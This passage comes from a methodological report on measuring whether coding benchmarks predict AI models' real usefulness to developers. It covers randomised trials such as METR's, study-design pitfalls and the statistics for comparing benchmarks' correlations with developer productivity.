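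Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of the best answers towards their own level. They may also have prompted the models less effectively, and they had only a basic text chat. Developers might do better because they can run code to see whether it works, while consultants have no such test for a report. However, a developer who misunderstands a correct but unfamiliar solution might rewrite it, as the consultants apparently did.

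This plateau does not appear in every study. In an earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested 13 models with 300 professional translators. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced the time they took by 12.3% and raised their translations' grades by a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale. Slower translators saved 21.1% of their time, compared with 4.9% for faster ones. If developers differ as much, a comparison of two models could show a large gap among beginners and almost none among experts.

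### Setting evaluation tasks side by side

Together, these experiments give modest support to the idea that people tend to do better with a clearly higher-scoring model, but they provide no reliable way to predict how much a gap in scores will affect the time people take or the quality of their work. This conclusion applies only to scores in general, because neither RealHumanEval nor Merali's experiments directly compared two evaluation tasks.

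Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, came closer, although they measured satisfaction instead of productivity. They randomly chose the model for each new conversation in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. One test compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and a later one compared Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. Users could rate the agent from one to five stars after each piece of work. They rated Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 about 8% lower than Sonnet 4.

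The researchers then sorted the conversations by kind of work and matched each kind with a similar benchmark. In the table, a positive number means the newer model did better.

| Kind of work | Sonnet 4 over 3.7: benchmark | Sonnet 4 over 3.7: user ratings | GPT-5 over Sonnet 4: benchmark | GPT-5 over Sonnet 4: user ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +22.8% | +24.2% | +21.8% | +4.0% |
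| Repairing automated builds and checks | −4.4% | +20.0% | +28.9% | +24.1% |
| Fixing reported issues | +12.4% | +15.7% | +1.8% | +7.5% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +9.7% | +14.1% | +15.8% | −6.1% |
| Research | 0.0% | +11.6% | +14.6% | −7.8% |
| Administrative tasks | +2.3% | +4.1% | −0.8% | −4.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −5.5% | +0.6% | +19.0% | −17.9% |

GPT-5 led on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of work. The largest gap was in writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19% on the benchmark but trailed by 18% in the ratings. This is direct evidence against choosing a benchmark just because it looks most like the work, at least when the aim is to please users. The ratings probably reflected more than taste, since users also sent 16% fewer code changes to their repositories with GPT-5.

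Three of the seven benchmarks (writing tests, fixing reported issues and administrative tasks) put the models in the same order as the ratings for both pairs. This doesn't establish that they are the best predictors. If all seven benchmarks ordered each pair at random, each would have a one-in-four chance of matching the ratings on both pairs, and three or more would do so about 24% of the time. Some of the ratings also came from as few as 35 conversations.

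Chen and colleagues report a correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences of 0.66 for the Claude models and −0.18 for the comparison with GPT-5, though the rounded figures above give about +0.3 for GPT-5. With only seven kinds of work, none of these values is clearly different from zero. They also measure whether one model's lead is larger on the kinds of work where users prefer it, which is different from predictive validity. To judge the benchmark for writing tests, for example, researchers would need to compare results in that row of the table across many pairs of models.

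*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does compare evaluation tasks across several models, again using preference as the outcome. It compares each task's ranking of agents with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with coding agents. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The τ was 0.53 for DeepSWE, in which the agent works without a user; 0.60 for SWE-Together, which simulates users; and 0.80 for SWE-WhatIf's own benchmark, which simulates users based on recorded sessions. If there are no ties, DeepSWE puts about 77% of pairs of agents in the same order as Agent Arena, and SWE-WhatIf does so for 90%.

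Adding a realistic user to the evaluation task may make its scores a better guide to which agents people like. It is unknown whether the scores would also better predict which agents save time, since users worked faster with one of the two CodeLlama models but rated the other higher. A platform like OpenHands, which can already assign models at random during real work, could test this by recording how much human time each finished task takes.

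## What must a controlled study control for?

When a platform assigns models at random, its groups are comparable at the start. But random assignment doesn't affect who signs up or keep people in their assigned group. METR had both problems when it tried to repeat its 2025 trial with newer tools.

### METR's late-2025 experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025. It covered 57 open-source developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, the researchers decided at random whether developers could use AI for each task, but METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

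| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. The +19% and −18% figures describe different groups, because only ten of the original 16 developers came back. Both late-2025 intervals also include zero.

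METR is more worried about the developers and tasks that never entered the experiment. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR thinks this happened mainly because developers expected more from AI than before, and that the pay cut probably contributed.

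Holding back such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose every task takes 100 minutes without AI, and AI cuts half of them to 95 minutes and the other half to 40. If developers submit everything, AI reduces the average time by 32.5%. If they withhold half of the tasks that AI cuts to 40 minutes, the measured saving falls to about 23%, and if they withhold all of them, it falls to 5%. Random assignment can't prevent this, because it only applies to tasks that developers submit. Losing the developers who benefit most has the same effect.

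METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup, though it expects the bias to be limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for evidence of this bias in the tasks that developers did submit. AI cut completion time by about 6% overall, with a 12% cut on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour and 5% on the rest. So the forecasts seem to partly predict which tasks gain most, even though developers in the first trial were far too optimistic on average.

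TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest measured gains, which raised the estimated speedup to 20%. It deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, including the one-hour threshold, and does not present 20% as a best guess.

METR also doubts the times recorded by developers who ran several agents at once, because these developers often could not tell how long each task took. AI would look slower than it was if they counted the whole wait for an agent, and faster if they forgot some of the time they spent checking its work. METR concludes that its central estimate is probably a bad proxy for AI's real effect on these developers.

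### Who takes part and which tasks enter

Higher pay might have kept more developers in METR's later experiment, but the original rate was three times as high. Researchers with tight budgets often recruit people they can pay less. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts on experiments that measure how AI affects human performance. One expert studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Programming experiments can also save money by recruiting students, but their results may not apply to professionals.

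Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Another expert expected a complete novice to gain little from it, but thought the same person might do much better after six months of learning. Researchers can measure this skill with a screening test, then randomise beginners and experienced users separately so that each arm gets a similar mix. This works less well in a small study, where some groups may contain only a few people.

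Assigning developers to groups by their prior AI use is much worse, because any difference between the groups could come from the developers rather than the AI. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) divided developers into groups with and without AI in this way, according to how often they already used it.

A trial with social scientists suggests how misleading it can be to compare people who chose to use a tool with people who did not. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who had not. Anthropic also gave 400 non-adopters access to Claude Code at random. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Some of the difference between these two results may reflect how long papers take to finish,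 but early adopters may also have been more productive to begin with.

To stop developers from withholding tasks, researchers can ask for the whole list of upcoming work and draw the study tasks from it at random. The developers then lose some control over their week, and a few may refuse to take part. An easier remedy is to let developers withhold tasks but ask them to log each withheld task and forecast how long it would take in every arm. The study would still lack results for those tasks, but the researchers could see how many there are and whether they differ from the rest.

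### Tasks, developers or teams?

If researchers randomise tasks, each developer works with every model, so differences in skill mostly cancel out. But a developer who must use a weaker model for one task can postpone that task, or reuse an idea that a stronger model supplied for another. Randomising developers avoids most of these problems, although each developer then provides evidence about only one model.

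Neither choice deals well with effects on colleagues. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, and the reviewer may well be in a different arm from the code's author. Suppose five developers on a team of ten use model A, the other five use model B, and all ten review one another's code. Compared with B, A saves its users 20 minutes per task but adds 15 minutes of review. If each developer finishes one task, the extra review averages 7.5 minutes per developer. A users are then 12.5 minutes ahead of where they would be if everyone used B, and B users are 7.5 minutes behind. The study would measure a saving of 20 minutes per task, but switching the whole team from B to A would save only five.

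Researchers can avoid this by counting review time toward the task that caused it, if reviewers are willing to log it. But that does not cover delays, such as a developer waiting because the reviewers are busy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to fit the way people affect one another. Here that would mean assigning whole teams to a model. The results would be much less precise, since a company with 200 developers in teams of ten has only 20 units to assign.

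### Harness, speed and model names

A controlled study must control for the harness, because a difference between harnesses can look like a difference between models. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) recruited 59 computer science students and compared a coding agent with a chatbot. The agent's users were more productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend. Chatbot users sent more prompts in the first task (11.6 against 5.8) but fewer when they had to extend the code (4.7 against 6.8). If one group in a study used model A in an agent and the other used model B in a chat window, nobody could tell whether the models or the harnesses caused the difference in results.

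Putting every model in the same harness removes differences between harnesses, but it may handicap a model whose maker designed a harness for it. Researchers can instead treat each model and its usual harness as a single product. In either case, they should run the benchmarks in the same harness that developers use. Otherwise, a poor match between scores and results could come from the difference in harness rather than from the evaluation task.

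The slow replies of CodeLlama-34b in RealHumanEval suggest that a study should also control for response time. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez studied response time in a cooking game in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*. An AI player acted at its native speed in one study, and the researchers slowed it to a human pace in another. A programming study could likewise add an arm in which the faster model waits before it replies.

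For a team buying a model, speed is part of the product and should stay in the comparison. But most benchmark scores ignore waiting time, so a model with an accurate, higher score could still help developers less because they wait longer for it. The extra arm, with artificial delays, would show how much of the difference comes from speed, but it would require more participants and the delays would annoy some of them.

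Developers who know they have the newest model may give it harder work or check its output less carefully. A study can't hide the assignment from developers if one arm has no AI, as Paskov and colleagues point out, but it often can if both arms have a model. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared a new programming tool with Claude Code and called them Assistant-1 and Assistant-2. Kini and colleagues also hid from Google's developers which version of Gemini they were using, but some noticed a drop in quality.

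Hiding the model's name works only until participants recognise the model from its behaviour. Researchers can ask participants at the end to guess which model they used. If far more than half guess correctly in a two-model study, their expectations may have influenced the results. But a correct guess can also mean that one model was obviously better, so researchers should also ask participants for the reasons behind their guesses.

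### Practice and order

People get faster as they learn a tool. The software developer Simon Willison noted that 56% of the participants in METR's 2025 trial had never used Cursor, the main tool in the study. If one arm uses a familiar tool and the other an unfamiliar one, a short study partly measures familiarity.

When each developer uses both models, the study must also control for the order in which they use them. In a crossover, half the participants start with model A and half with model B, and then they swap. The figures below assume that A saves five minutes per task compared with B, and that everyone is ten minutes faster in the second session.

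| Group | First session | Second session | Apparent saving from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | A: 55 minutes | B: 50 minutes | −5 minutes |
| Starts with B | B: 60 minutes | A: 45 minutes | +15 minutes |

Each group alone gives the wrong answer, but their average is the correct five minutes. The average will be wrong too if practice with one model helps more than practice with the other. If people learn from using A to write detailed prompts that also work well with B, then B will look better than it should in the group that starts with A.

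The Aporia study varied the order of both the tools and the tasks, and gave participants a ten-minute tutorial before each 25-minute task. These controls prevent some obvious mistakes, but people need much longer than ten minutes to adapt to a new way of working. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) allowed more time for this. It observed four engineers on two days, eight weeks apart, at a German company that programs industrial robots. Each engineer did six types of task once with an agent and once without AI. The second day used new versions of the tasks so nobody could copy an earlier solution.

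The engineers' work with the agent improved by the second day, but the researchers had also changed the agent between the two days. On the first day, the engineers had to call up prepared instructions themselves and rarely did so as intended. On the second day, the agent automatically received the programming manual and other background. Practice, the new set-up or both could explain the improvement, and four people are too few to separate the two effects. Giving everyone several weeks with both models before measuring would help, but a model is more likely to change during a longer study.

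### Broken assignments and unfinished tasks

Some participants ignore their assignment. In Anthropic's trial, the control group also used AI. For example, 34% of researchers with free access to Claude Code used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. The gaps were similar for analysis (42% against 35%) and for checking whether results were robust (39% against 28%). Small gaps like these hide large effects:

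difference between arms = effect of using the tool × difference in the share of people who use it

If using an agent raised someone's output by 50%, and assignment raised use by ten percentage points, the difference between the arms would be only about 5% of normal output.

Researchers should compare all participants by assigned arm, including those who broke the rules, because rule-breakers are unlikely to be typical. Developers who find a way around a weak model, for example, may be the ones whose work needs a strong one. Researchers can then estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment by dividing the difference in outcomes between arms by the difference in use. If the difference in use is 0.1, this division also makes the confidence interval ten times as wide. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested ways to improve compliance, including monitoring, restricted laptops,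 and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to cheating. Tight restrictions, though, make the setting less like ordinary work.

Unfinished tasks can distort results just as badly. In METR's late-2025 experiment, some developers were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. For example, two tasks might take one hour and ten hours without AI, and 50 minutes and five hours with it. If developers finish both tasks in both arms, AI cuts the average time from 5.5 hours to about 2.9. If they abandon the ten-hour task in the arm without AI, the average in that arm falls to one hour, and AI seems to almost triple the time.

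A study can avoid this by comparing the share of tasks that developers finish within a set time limit. Fares and Herbold stopped the engineers when the time for a task ran out. But a limit can change how people work. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* acknowledges that its 25-minute limit may have exaggerated differences in strategy between people with and without AI. If there is no limit, researchers should record how long a developer worked before giving up, and treat that as the minimum time the task would have taken.

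### Grading, and models that change

Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work and the amount of documentation and tests differed between the two conditions. When this happens, comparing times is misleading unless someone also grades the work. A grader who knows which model wrote the code may look harder for faults in code from the model with the worse reputation. Researchers should remove model names from commits and pull requests and give the work to graders in random order. Hiding the condition is easier when every arm uses AI, since graders can't identify the arm by looking for signs of AI-written code. It also requires graders from outside the team, who may need longer to understand the project.

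A model can also change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts had planned an experiment around models that could run code and install tools, then saw the same model begin to refuse more often. The comparison is still fair if the change affects every arm equally, although the results then describe a changing system. If the change affects only one arm, the study no longer compares the models the researchers meant to test.

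Researchers should ideally use fixed versions of the models and harness, although this depends on the provider's cooperation and makes the study less like real use, where tools update constantly. If they can't fix the versions, they should at least run all the arms at the same time and record the version used for each task. Many studies do not report which model they used. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) planned to examine whether the choice of model affected results, but dropped that analysis partly because several studies did not name the exact model. Without that information, nobody can match a developer result to a benchmark score.

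### METR's proposed redesigns

METR listed six ways to continue its research after the problems of late 2025. The table shows what each would improve and what it would give up.

| Redesign | What it improves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or break their assignment | Costs more per hour and misses slow changes in how people work |
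| Records of real AI use | Covers ordinary work on a large scale | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | Cheap, and can ask about the value of new kinds of work | People must guess what they would have done without AI |
| Fixed tasks | Developers can't withhold tasks | Leaves out developers' own choice of work |
| Tests of agents working alone | Quick to repeat for each new model | Measures no developer's results |
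| Assigning each developer to one condition for all tasks | Less selection of tasks | More developers may refuse, and effects are harder to detect |

The records and questionnaires could help researchers choose outcomes and describe everyday work, but they would reintroduce the problems that experiments avoid. Tests of agents working alone are themselves benchmarks, so they can't establish whether benchmarks predict usefulness to developers. The shorter experiments, the fixed tasks and assignment by developer are the useful options for comparing evaluation tasks. All three are easier if nobody has to work without AI.

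### Comparing models with each other

METR needed an arm without AI because it wanted to know how much AI helps. A study that compares evaluation tasks has a different aim. It needs to know whether a difference in score between two models matches a difference in utility, and the time developers would take without AI cancels out of that comparison:

(time without AI − time with A) − (time without AI − time with B) = time with B − time with A

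An arm without AI would therefore add nothing to the comparison between A and B, and it would use up participants. With 200 developers and four models, leaving it out lets each arm have 50 people instead of 40.

Comparing two models would also remove much of the refusal problem. Someone who will not spend 20 hours on a job that AI could finish in two may be willing to use either of two good models. Some developers will still object if one model is clearly worse, as they did at Google. A wider gap in quality between the models therefore makes their effects easier to tell apart but leads to more refusals.

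Differences between models are often much smaller than the benefit of having a model. In RealHumanEval, participants with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less per task than those without a model, but only 14 seconds less than those with CodeLlama-34b. A study of that size had some chance of detecting the 78-second difference but very little chance of detecting the 14-second one.

Comparing only models also doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. If tasks take 104 minutes with model A and 130 minutes with model B, A is better, but developers might need only 100 minutes without either. A company deciding whether to pay for AI would need a study that also measures work without it. Comparing evaluation tasks doesn't require that measurement, because a speedup or slowdown shared by all the models doesn't change the differences between them.

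In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* reported a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each participant eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

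The pilot avoided several problems of the late-2025 experiment. Participants could not withhold tasks, both groups had a capable model, and time spent waiting for an agent did not count as human work. But it covered only one task and one pair of models. Every benchmark on which Fable 5 beats Opus 4.6 correctly predicts the direction of the pilot's result, so the pilot can't show which of those benchmarks predicts best.

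### Assigned tasks or developers' own?

When researchers assign the tasks, everyone faces the same problem, so differences between tasks add no noise. Researchers can also prepare hidden tests and train graders in advance. Hua objects that such tasks do not show whether developers get more of their actual work done. Participants may not know the code, and they have no reason to care whether anyone can maintain it later.

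Developers' own tasks are more realistic than assigned ones but vary widely. METR's late-2025 tasks came from 143 repositories, and some developers attempted different kinds of work once they had agents. The main argument for using fixed tasks instead was that developers withheld some of their own, but they should withhold fewer when every arm has a good model. For a company choosing between models, developers' own tasks, drawn at random from a complete list, are probably the better main test. If it has time, the company could add a few assigned tasks to check whether one arm happened to get easier work.

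The choice of tasks for developers can also influence which evaluation task appears to predict usefulness best. The invented figures below show minutes saved per task compared with an older model. Model A scores highest on a function-writing benchmark, and model B on an issue-resolution benchmark.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on writing functions | 10 | 4 |
| Saving on resolving issues | 2 | 8 |
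| Average if 80% of tasks are functions | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Average if 20% of tasks are functions | 3.6 | 7.2 |

If w is the share of function-writing tasks, each model's average is

w × saving on functions + (1 − w) × saving on issues

A leads whenever w is above one half. With the same models, each benchmark therefore predicts the winner of a study made up mostly of its own kind of task. A vendor could exploit this when choosing tasks, but a study's mix can also be skewed unintentionally because short functions are convenient to test in a laboratory.

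In Fares and Herbold's study, the agent did not make the engineers more productive overall, but it did help them write highly repetitive movement routines. A study limited to those routines would have made the agent look useful for robot programming in general. The researchers avoided this by having the team's leader choose tasks from real projects to cover the range of daily work.

Researchers who compare evaluation tasks should base the study's mix of tasks on records of the work they want to predict, and fix that mix before they see how the models score. They should also report results for each kind of task, so that a team with a different workload can calculate its own average. This makes the study larger, because it needs enough tasks of each kind. The study tasks should not come from the benchmarks themselves, since a model that has memorised the answers would do well on both the benchmarks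 and the study.

### A checklist for published studies

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for people who run such studies. For someone who only wants to know whether a study supports one benchmark over another, a shorter list will catch most of the serious problems:

- **Arms:** Did the researchers randomly assign several models, including some that the benchmarks rank differently? A comparison with no AI is not enough.
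- **Missing data:** How many people refused, how many tasks did they withhold or abandon, and did this differ between arms?
- **Compliance:** Which model did people actually use, and does the main analysis keep them in their assigned arm?
- **Set-up:** Does the study name the exact model versions and harness, and do the benchmark scores come from the same ones?
- **Expectations:** Did developers or graders know which model they were dealing with?
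- **Practice:** Did participants have time to learn each tool, and did the researchers vary the order if people used more than one?
- **Colleagues:** Does the outcome include time that reviewers in other arms spent on the code?
- **Tasks:** Who chose the mix of tasks, and would the same benchmark still predict best with a different mix?

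## How many models and developers would be needed?

A study can meet every item on that checklist and still be too small. Recruiting more developers only partly solves this, because comparing evaluation tasks also requires enough models.

### Each model is one point

To see how well a score predicts usefulness, researchers can plot each model as one point, with its score on one axis and its measured usefulness to developers on the other. Having 3,000 people use a model instead of 30 makes its point more accurate but doesn't add another point. With four models, even a score unrelated to usefulness has a one-in-ten chance of showing a correlation of 0.8 or more.

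Comparing the models in pairs doesn't solve this problem. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, but researchers who know how 12 of the models differ from the thirteenth can calculate the other 66 differences by subtraction.

A method called Fisher's transformation shows how uncertain a correlation r is when it comes from n models. It converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin of error there, and converts the two ends back:

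z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with 95% limits z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

With seven models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.97. Fisher's transformation converts 0.8 to a z of 1.10, and the margin is 1.96 ÷ √(7 − 3) = 0.98. The limits on the z scale are therefore 0.12 and 2.08, which convert back to the correlations above.

| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
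|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 13 | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

RealHumanEval tested seven models, four of them in its chat arms, and Merali's experiments tested 13. If a task's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with usefulness across four models, it could still be true that higher-scoring models are usually less useful. With the same correlation across 13 models, higher-scoring models almost certainly tend to be more useful, but the scores could predict usefulness anywhere from moderately to extremely well.

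*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when measuring how well two benchmarks agree. It used 15, which it says is enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. Choosing between two evaluation tasks that both predict usefulness fairly well is harder.

Closely related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. RealHumanEval's seven models include chat and autocomplete versions of the same three, and each pair probably shares many strengths and faults. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models from 31 families and treated the family, not the model, as the unit when calculating confidence intervals. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected its 114 models so that the patterns of right and wrong answers for any two correlated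 below 0.8. A developer study could use the same rule to avoid paying to test a near-duplicate model.

### Comparing two evaluation tasks

Suppose a study of 13 models finds that an issue-resolution score has a correlation of 0.8 with developer utility and a function-writing score has a correlation of 0.5. Tested separately, the first correlation is significantly different from zero and the second isn't. These tests don't show that issue resolution predicts better, because neither compares the two correlations.

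One correlation can be significant and another not, even though the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Researchers therefore need to test the difference itself, as Graham and Baldwin (2014) explain in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*. They studied automated scores for machine translation, where researchers also wanted to know which score best matched an expensive human measurement.

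Graham and Baldwin recommend Williams's test, which allows for the fact that both scores are compared with the same outcome on the same models. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores' correlations with utility, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

t = (r₁ − r₂)√[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] ÷ √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

If the two scores correlate 0.6 with each other, K is 0.23. With 13 models, the numerator is 1.31 and the denominator is 0.76, so t is about 1.73, below the 2.23 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the same correlations, the study would need 19 models to reach significance.

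The number depends heavily on how different the two evaluation tasks are as predictors:

| Correlations with utility | Correlation between the scores | Models needed for a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.0 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 61 |

A study with eight or ten models can therefore distinguish a very good benchmark from a useless one, but it is very unlikely to distinguish a very good benchmark from a good one.

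Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are based on the study observing exactly the correlations in the table. If 0.8 and 0.5 are the true values, the observed correlations will vary around them, and a study with 19 models will find a significant difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 35 models. The calculation also leaves out measurement noise in the scores and the developers' results.

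For a given gap between r₁ and r₂, the test is more sensitive when the two scores correlate more strongly with each other. If that correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.6, 13 models would give a t of 2.70, which is significant. But the more strongly the scores correlate with each other, the less their correlations with utility can differ. If they correlate 0.99 with each other and one correlates 0.8 with utility, the other's correlation with utility must fall between 0.71 and 0.88. Researchers therefore gain nothing by choosing two benchmarks whose scores are almost perfectly correlated.

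In translation, many apparent improvements were not significant under this test. Graham and Baldwin applied it to scores entered in a 2012 competition and found that only 34% significantly outperformed BLEU, the standard score, for a given pair of languages, and that none did so for every pair.

Later work gives some reasons for caution about Williams's test. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten tests of this kind. Williams's was the most accurate when the data followed a normal distribution, but none of the ten stayed accurate for every other distribution. The smallest simulated samples had 20 observations, more than the number of models in any developer study so far. The calculation itself is easy, because free software such as the R package *cocor* runs tests for comparing correlations.

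### Resampling models and tasks

An alternative is to estimate the uncertainty from the data, without assuming a normal distribution. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, did this for automated scores of text summaries. Applied to coding benchmarks, their preferred method for confidence intervals, the bootstrap, would work like this:

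1. From the 13 models in the study, draw 13 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some models will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw each benchmark's problems at random in the same way.
3. Recalculate both scores from the drawn problems, and their correlations with utility across the drawn models.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

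A developer study should also redraw the developers in each arm, since a different group would have produced different times.

Resampling only the problems treats the models as fixed, so the interval describes how well the benchmark predicts utility for those particular models. A buyer wants to know how well it predicts utility for a new model. To measure how much this matters, Deutsch and colleagues split their summarisation systems and source texts into two halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other.

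| Method | Intervals that contained the other half's correlation (three datasets) |
|---|---|
| Redraw the texts only | 58–70% |
| Redraw the systems only | 76–81% |
| Redraw both | 82–98% |
| Fisher's transformation | 72–87% |

Redrawing both texts and systems did best. The low figures for redrawing only texts indicate that more of the uncertainty came from the choice of systems, which correspond to the models in a developer study.

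Fisher's method did better than it seems, because the other half's correlation has random error of its own. Even a perfect interval for the true correlation would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. But anyone predicting how well a benchmark will rank the next batch of models faces the same extra error and needs the wider interval.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for checking which of two scores predicts better. The test puts both scores on the same scale, swaps them at random, and counts how often the swapped data produce a difference in correlation as large as the observed one. In their simulation with 16 systems, it detected a real difference more often than Williams's test, which almost never did. They attribute the failure of Williams's test to the modest correlations in their data, which were around 0.6, whereas those for translation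 scores often reach 0.9.

Their version swaps the scores of individual summaries, which is possible because each summary has both scores. When two coding benchmarks contain different problems, researchers can only swap a model's overall score on one with its overall score on the other. With four models, there are just 16 ways to do this, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/16, or about 6%. Bootstrapping also works poorly with few models. When a study has seven, each resample contains fewer than five different models on average.

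### How many developers per model?

The number of people depends on how much their results vary and how small a difference the study must detect. For two arms of equal size, an 80% chance of finding a difference at the 5% significance level requires

people per arm = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

RealHumanEval is a useful guide because it measured time per task with several models. The average was 358 seconds, with a standard deviation of 153. To detect a 10% difference, or 35.8 seconds, each arm would need 2 × (2.8 × 153 ÷ 35.8)², or about 286 people.

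| Difference in time per task | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,146 |
| 10% | 286 |
| 20% | 72 |
| 31% | 30 |

Each arm of RealHumanEval had about 30 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of around 31% or more. Mozannar and colleagues had planned for 50 per arm, which would have lowered this threshold to 24%. When recruitment fell short, they combined the autocomplete and chat arms for each kind of model, which gave roughly 60 people per group and a threshold of about 22%. To detect the 14-second gap between GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b, they would have needed nearly 1,900 people per group.

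These calculations depend on whether the 153 seconds measures variation between tasks or between people's averages. Mozannar and colleagues report it alongside the 888 tasks but do not specify which it is. If it measures variation between tasks, averages over three or four tasks would vary less, and the number of people needed to detect a 10% difference could fall from 286 to as few as 80.

The published confidence intervals suggest that the standard deviation of 153 seconds describes variation between people rather than between single tasks. With 30 people in each arm, that would give a standard error of about 11% of the average time, close to the roughly 12% and 10% implied by the intervals for the two comparisons between chat models. If the 153 seconds described single tasks, the intervals should have been much narrower. The charts of time per task also show each participant as one data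 point.

These numbers come from short exercises that everyone did in the same editor. A study of developers' own, more varied tasks would need more participants or many tasks from each participant.

### How noise hides a good predictor

Researchers who want to know how a score relates to usefulness don't need a significant difference between every pair of models. Thirteen rough measurements can still reveal a trend, but the rougher they are, the weaker the trend will look.

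Schultzberg gives the formula for this weakening, known as attenuation. With many comparisons, the observed squared correlation approaches

observed R² = κ<sub>S</sub> × κ<sub>Y</sub> × true R²

Each κ is a reliability, the share of the observed variation that is real:

κ = variance of the true differences ÷ (variance of the true differences + variance of the noise)

In Schultzberg's example, the true changes in an automated score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so κ<sub>S</sub> is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The true changes in the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds 0.09, so κ<sub>Y</sub> is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed value will be around 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and someone who saw only that value might discard a good predictor.

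The same formula shows what extra developers contribute. Suppose the models' true effects on time per task have a standard deviation of 5%, or about 18 seconds, and a noise-free benchmark score has a true correlation of 0.8 with them. Using RealHumanEval's standard deviation again:

| People per model | Reliability of measured utility | Correlation the study would tend to find |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
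| 100 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 286 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Noise also makes it harder to choose between evaluation tasks. With 100 people per model, true correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 would appear as 0.61 and 0.38. The gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.23, and the number of models needed to find a significant difference would rise from 19 to 44.

If the number of participants is fixed, it is usually better to spread them over more models. Under the same assumptions, a study that divided 1,300 people among 13 models would have about a 61% chance of showing that the score and utility are related at all. Dividing them among 26 models, with only 50 people each, would raise that chance to about 77%, because having twice as many models more than makes up for measuring each one less accurately.

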